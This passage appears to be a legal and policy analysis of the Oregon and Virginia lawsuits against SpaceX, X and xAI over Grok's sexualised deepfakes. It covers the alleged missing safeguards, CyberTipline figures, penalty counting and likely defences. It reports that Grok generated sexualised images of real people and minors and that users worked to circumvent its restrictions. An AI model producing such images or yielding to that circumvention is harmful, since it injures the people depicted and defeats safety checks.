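The case moved to federal court in May (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *Baltimore City's Suit Against Musk Heads To Federal Court*). No later ruling seems to be public. Oregon and Virginia have a better chance of keeping their cases in state court. Federal courts can hear disputes between citizens of different states. For this purpose, a city normally counts as a citizen of its state, but the state does not. To move a state's case, the companies would need some other reason, such as a question of federal law.

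### What Oregon and Virginia allege

Oregon and Virginia filed separate but coordinated lawsuits. They were the first US states to sue over the matter, according to *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes* (Stanciuc, 2026). Both hired the law firm of Matthew Platkin, who was New Jersey's attorney general when that state signed the August 2025 letters about deepfakes. SpaceX had told investors in October that Virginia was considering legal action.

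Dan Rayfield, Oregon's attorney general, sued in Multnomah County Circuit Court in Portland. *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (Silverman, 2026) lists four defendants: SpaceX, X Corp. and two companies named SpaceX Super Intelligence, one a corporation and one a limited liability company. Oregon alleges they broke its Unlawful Trade Practices Act by misrepresenting Grok's safety features, failing to disclose risks they knew about and engaging in "unconscionable" practices.

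Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, sued in a state court in Richmond under the Virginia Consumer Protection Act. Rankin reports that Virginia accuses the companies of falsely claiming to have "implemented and enforced safeguards" against harmful sexual images. Both states want financial penalties, the return of profits and court orders to stop the alleged practices.

Virginia also alleges that Musk led a decision to use sexual content to set Grok apart from its rivals, according to The Record, and that the companies "stripped out industry-standard safeguards" to promote a "lagging product". These are probably the hardest allegations to prove from outside, because they concern what executives decided and why.

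Both complaints draw heavily on journalism, so the states will need the companies' own records. If the cases survive early motions to dismiss, the states can demand internal messages and test results and question employees under oath. This evidence would answer some questions that outside researchers could not, such as which filters Grok had in December and who knew they were failing.

Oregon is more specific about the missing protections. It says that Grok lacked

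- adequate red-teaming before release, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave;
- adequate filtering of users' requests and of finished images;
- evaluations by independent outsiders; and
- effective monitoring of the methods people used to get round its restrictions.

The states call such measures standard in the industry. The Reuters tests of rival chatbots support that claim for filtering, but the states will need more evidence about outside evaluations, because a chatbot's refusals show little about who tested it before release.

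Some of the attorneys general's public statements go beyond the evidence. Rayfield accused xAI of lying about "non-existent safety measures", but xAI had at least a filter for CSAM requests. In his own complaint, as Silverman describes it, Rayfield mostly calls the protections inadequate. The Record reports that he and Jones said Grok had made victims of millions of people. No count supports that figure, because the estimates in the millions are of images, not people.

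### The reports to the CyberTipline

Oregon also cites evidence that played little part in the January letter. US companies report suspected child sexual exploitation to the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. According to Silverman, xAI and X Corp. together submitted 116,850 reports in December 2025 and 220,234 in January 2026, an 88 percent increase.

The rise in X's CSAM reports could be a sign that Grok's safeguards had failed, as Oregon contends. But federal law requires companies to report CSAM they know about, so the number also rises when they search harder or when users complain more during a scandal. A low number can mean that a company is failing to report CSAM it knows about. X's reports also include material unrelated to Grok.

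A more damaging figure from Oregon is that investigators could initially act on fewer than 13,500 of the more than 135,000 reports xAI has submitted since the beginning of 2025, because the rest lacked information they needed. SpaceXSI says in its defence that it notifies law enforcement about offenders, but that defence is much weaker if nine in ten of its reports were of little immediate use.

### Why the states used consumer protection law

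Consumer protection law targets businesses and is routinely enforced by attorneys general, while most deepfake laws target the person who makes or shares a picture. Consumer protection law also concerns what X and xAI themselves did and said, which may help the states avoid Section 230.

Another advantage of consumer protection law is that it does not depend on how much of someone's body a picture shows. If X misled consumers about whether Grok would put real people in bikinis, a state can sue over the misleading statement even when the picture is legal.

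The law is still an awkward fit for the harm. Its main purpose is to protect people who use or buy a product, but the people Grok hurt most were those in the photographs, and penalties go to the state. A deception claim also may not force changes to Grok, because a company can end a deception by withdrawing its promises without changing the product, and an image generator that is openly permissive might not deceive anyone.

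Oregon's claim of "unconscionable" practices and Baltimore's claim of unfairness address this problem because they challenge the conduct itself. Virginia's case, at least as news reports describe it, rests more on claims of misrepresentation.

### What the states have to prove

To prove deception, the states must show that the companies made false or misleading claims to consumers about safeguards. The claims the states cite vary in strength.

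X promised "zero tolerance" of child sexual exploitation in its rules. Its lawyers will probably say that this is a policy and not a guarantee, since every large social network carries some illegal material despite its rules. That answer is reasonable for pictures that users upload, but much less convincing for pictures posted by @Grok, because xAI ran that account.

X's 14 January announcement about revealing edits is more specific. Virginia calls it "false, deceptive or misleading" because people could still make the images through Grok's separate app and website. X can reply that it had promised only to restrict the @Grok account, which did largely stop producing them. That may not be enough, because a literally true statement can still mislead by omission. Many readers would have understood X to mean that Grok had stopped undressing people, and few would have known that the website worked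 separately.

However, that announcement came after the New Year surge, so nobody could have relied on it at the time. For December and early January, the states have to use the older policies, which are vaguer.

The states also have to reconcile their claim that Musk's companies assured users Grok was safe with their claim that the companies advertised it as rebellious and "spicy". The defence can argue that nobody who chose Grok for its lack of inhibition expected strict limits. Both claims can be true if the companies offered explicit pictures of fictional adults but prohibited those of real people, which is roughly what xAI's written policy did.

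To collect penalties, Virginia must also prove that the violations were wilful. It can make an initial case for this under its statute by showing that it notified a company by certified mail that a practice was illegal and that the company continued. The January letter, which Jones signed, probably doesn't qualify as that notice, because the attorneys general did not say that xAI had broken any particular law. The letter is still useful evidence that the company knew about the problem, at least for conduct after 23 January.

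### How the penalty depends on counting

Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation and plans to prove the number of violations at trial. *Virginia sues SpaceX, X and xAI over explicit, child exploitation deepfakes* (Blair and Lewis, 2026) reports that the state accuses the companies of misleading "millions of Virginians". The total penalty depends almost entirely on whether the court counts violations by statement, picture or person.

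Virginia has about 8.8 million residents, or 2.6 percent of the US population. According to Baltimore's complaint, X has 104 million users in the United States. If Virginians are as likely to use X as other Americans, about 2.7 million of them do, which is consistent with the state's "millions".

Oregon cites SpaceX filings that report about 550 million monthly users worldwide for Grok and X. Virginians would then be about 0.5 percent of all users. If they requested the same share of the 3 million sexualised images estimated by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, they would have requested about 15,000.

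| What counts as one violation | Approximate number | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Each misleading statement (ten, as an example) | 10 | $25,000 |
| Each sexualised image requested in Virginia | 15,000 | $37 million |
| Each Virginian with an X account | 2.7 million | $6.7 billion |

These are rough calculations, not predictions. Counting violations by picture fits Virginia's case poorly, because the state is suing over what the companies told people. Counting by person fits better, but many account holders never read X's rules or saw its announcement, and the companies would object to paying for each of them. The $2,500 is also a maximum, so a judge who thought the total excessive could award much less per violation. Oregon's statute allows up to $25,000 for each wilful violation, so the dispute over counting could matter even more there.

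States can win large sums when they act together. Meta's child-safety settlement with a multistate coalition in August 2026 totaled $17 billion, with $353 million guaranteed for Virginia, according to the Virginia Attorney General's *Attorney General Jay Jones on C-SPAN Discussing Landmark $353 Million Settlement* (2026).

SpaceX reported setting aside $354 million that same month for probable litigation losses, according to MLex's *SpaceX, xAI disclose $354 million in accruals for probable litigation losses* (2026). That amount covers lawsuits of every kind, and SpaceX reported it more than three months before Oregon and Virginia sued, so it gives little indication of what the company expects to pay over Grok.

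### SpaceXSI's reply and possible defences

SpaceXSI responded on the day of the lawsuits. In a statement that Silverman quotes, the company blamed people who had deliberately broken its terms and worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". It said that "sophisticated classifiers" now screen every prompt before Grok makes an image and check every output afterwards, and that Grok's protections are designed to refuse any request for explicit images of minors or real people.

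If those classifiers exist and work, they now address part of Oregon's complaint. The company didn't say in its statement when it introduced them, so it's unclear whether Grok had them at New Year. The statement is also a new public claim about safeguards, and the states could add it to their list of misleading assurances if testers find that Grok still makes explicit pictures of real people on request.

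The emphasis on circumvention is as hard to square with the Reuters tests as the company's earlier explanations were.

It is too early to know which defences the companies will use in court, but they could also argue that people who used X and Grok for free bought nothing, so there was no consumer transaction to protect. That argument would be harder to make for the period after 9 January, when @Grok was directing people to a paid subscription. Virginia alleges that the paywall did not stop the images and "simply made that generation profitable".

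They will probably also raise free speech, as xAI did in April when it sued Colorado over a 2024 law on discrimination by AI systems. xAI said the law violated its constitutional rights (Woodruff, *Elon Musk’s xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law*, 2026) and accused the state of trying to embed its "preferred views into the very fabric of AI systems" (Mealey's, *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State’s AI Act*, 2026).

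That argument is weak against a deception claim, because the First Amendment does not protect false or misleading advertising. It is stronger against the states' other demands. An order to redesign Grok would affect the pictures the model can make, many of them lawful, so SpaceXSI could argue that the order was too broad. A narrow order about sexualised images of real people would be easier to defend.

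X's terms require users to file their lawsuits in northern Texas. That clause should not limit where Oregon and Virginia can sue, because they are enforcing their own laws and did not sue as X users.

### Whether any Republican has sued

Republicans helped lead the January letter, but no Republican signatory appears to have sued over Grok's images by early December. Jones, Rayfield and New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, are Democrats, as are Bonta and Mayes, who opened the investigations in California and Arizona.

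Three lawsuits, all by Democrats, are too few to show that Republicans were unwilling to take on Musk. Democrats held the office in about two thirds of the 31 states that signed, so even if party made no difference, there would be about a 30 percent chance that all three plaintiffs were Democrats. Republican offices may also be investigating privately or waiting to see how the first cases go. A Republican lawsuit would still help the plaintiffs politically by making it harder to present the cases as a partisan attack on Musk.

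### Federal policy against state AI regulation

President Trump signed an executive order against state regulation of AI on 11 December 2025, six weeks before the letter. Under the order, the Justice Department had to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and states whose AI laws the administration considered too burdensome could lose some federal broadband money. The law firm Kelley Drye expected attorneys general to keep looking for constitutional ways to regulate AI while they dealt with the order's consequences.

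The order does not block the lawsuits by itself, because the administration needs Congress or a court to cancel a state law. The order is also aimed at laws about AI, whereas Oregon and Virginia are relying on general statutes from the 1970s that apply equally to car dealers and gyms. This gives the states another practical reason to prefer consumer protection law. The order also directs officials to draft a federal law that would override state laws but leave child-safety protections in place.

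The exception offers less protection than it seems to, because it concerns a proposal to Congress and covers children, while most of the people Grok digitally undressed were adults. The Justice Department has already supported xAI's challenge to Minnesota's ban on nudifying pictures, so federal officials are willing to oppose a state even over this kind of image.

Minnesota's new law covers a particular use of AI, which made it an obvious target. The department would find it harder to challenge an old ban on misleading consumers. But it could more plausibly object if Oregon or Virginia asked a judge for detailed rules on how SpaceXSI must train, test and filter Grok, because such an order would resemble AI regulation whatever law it was based on. The states may therefore have to choose between seeking the changes that would protect people best and seeking an order that is easier to defend.
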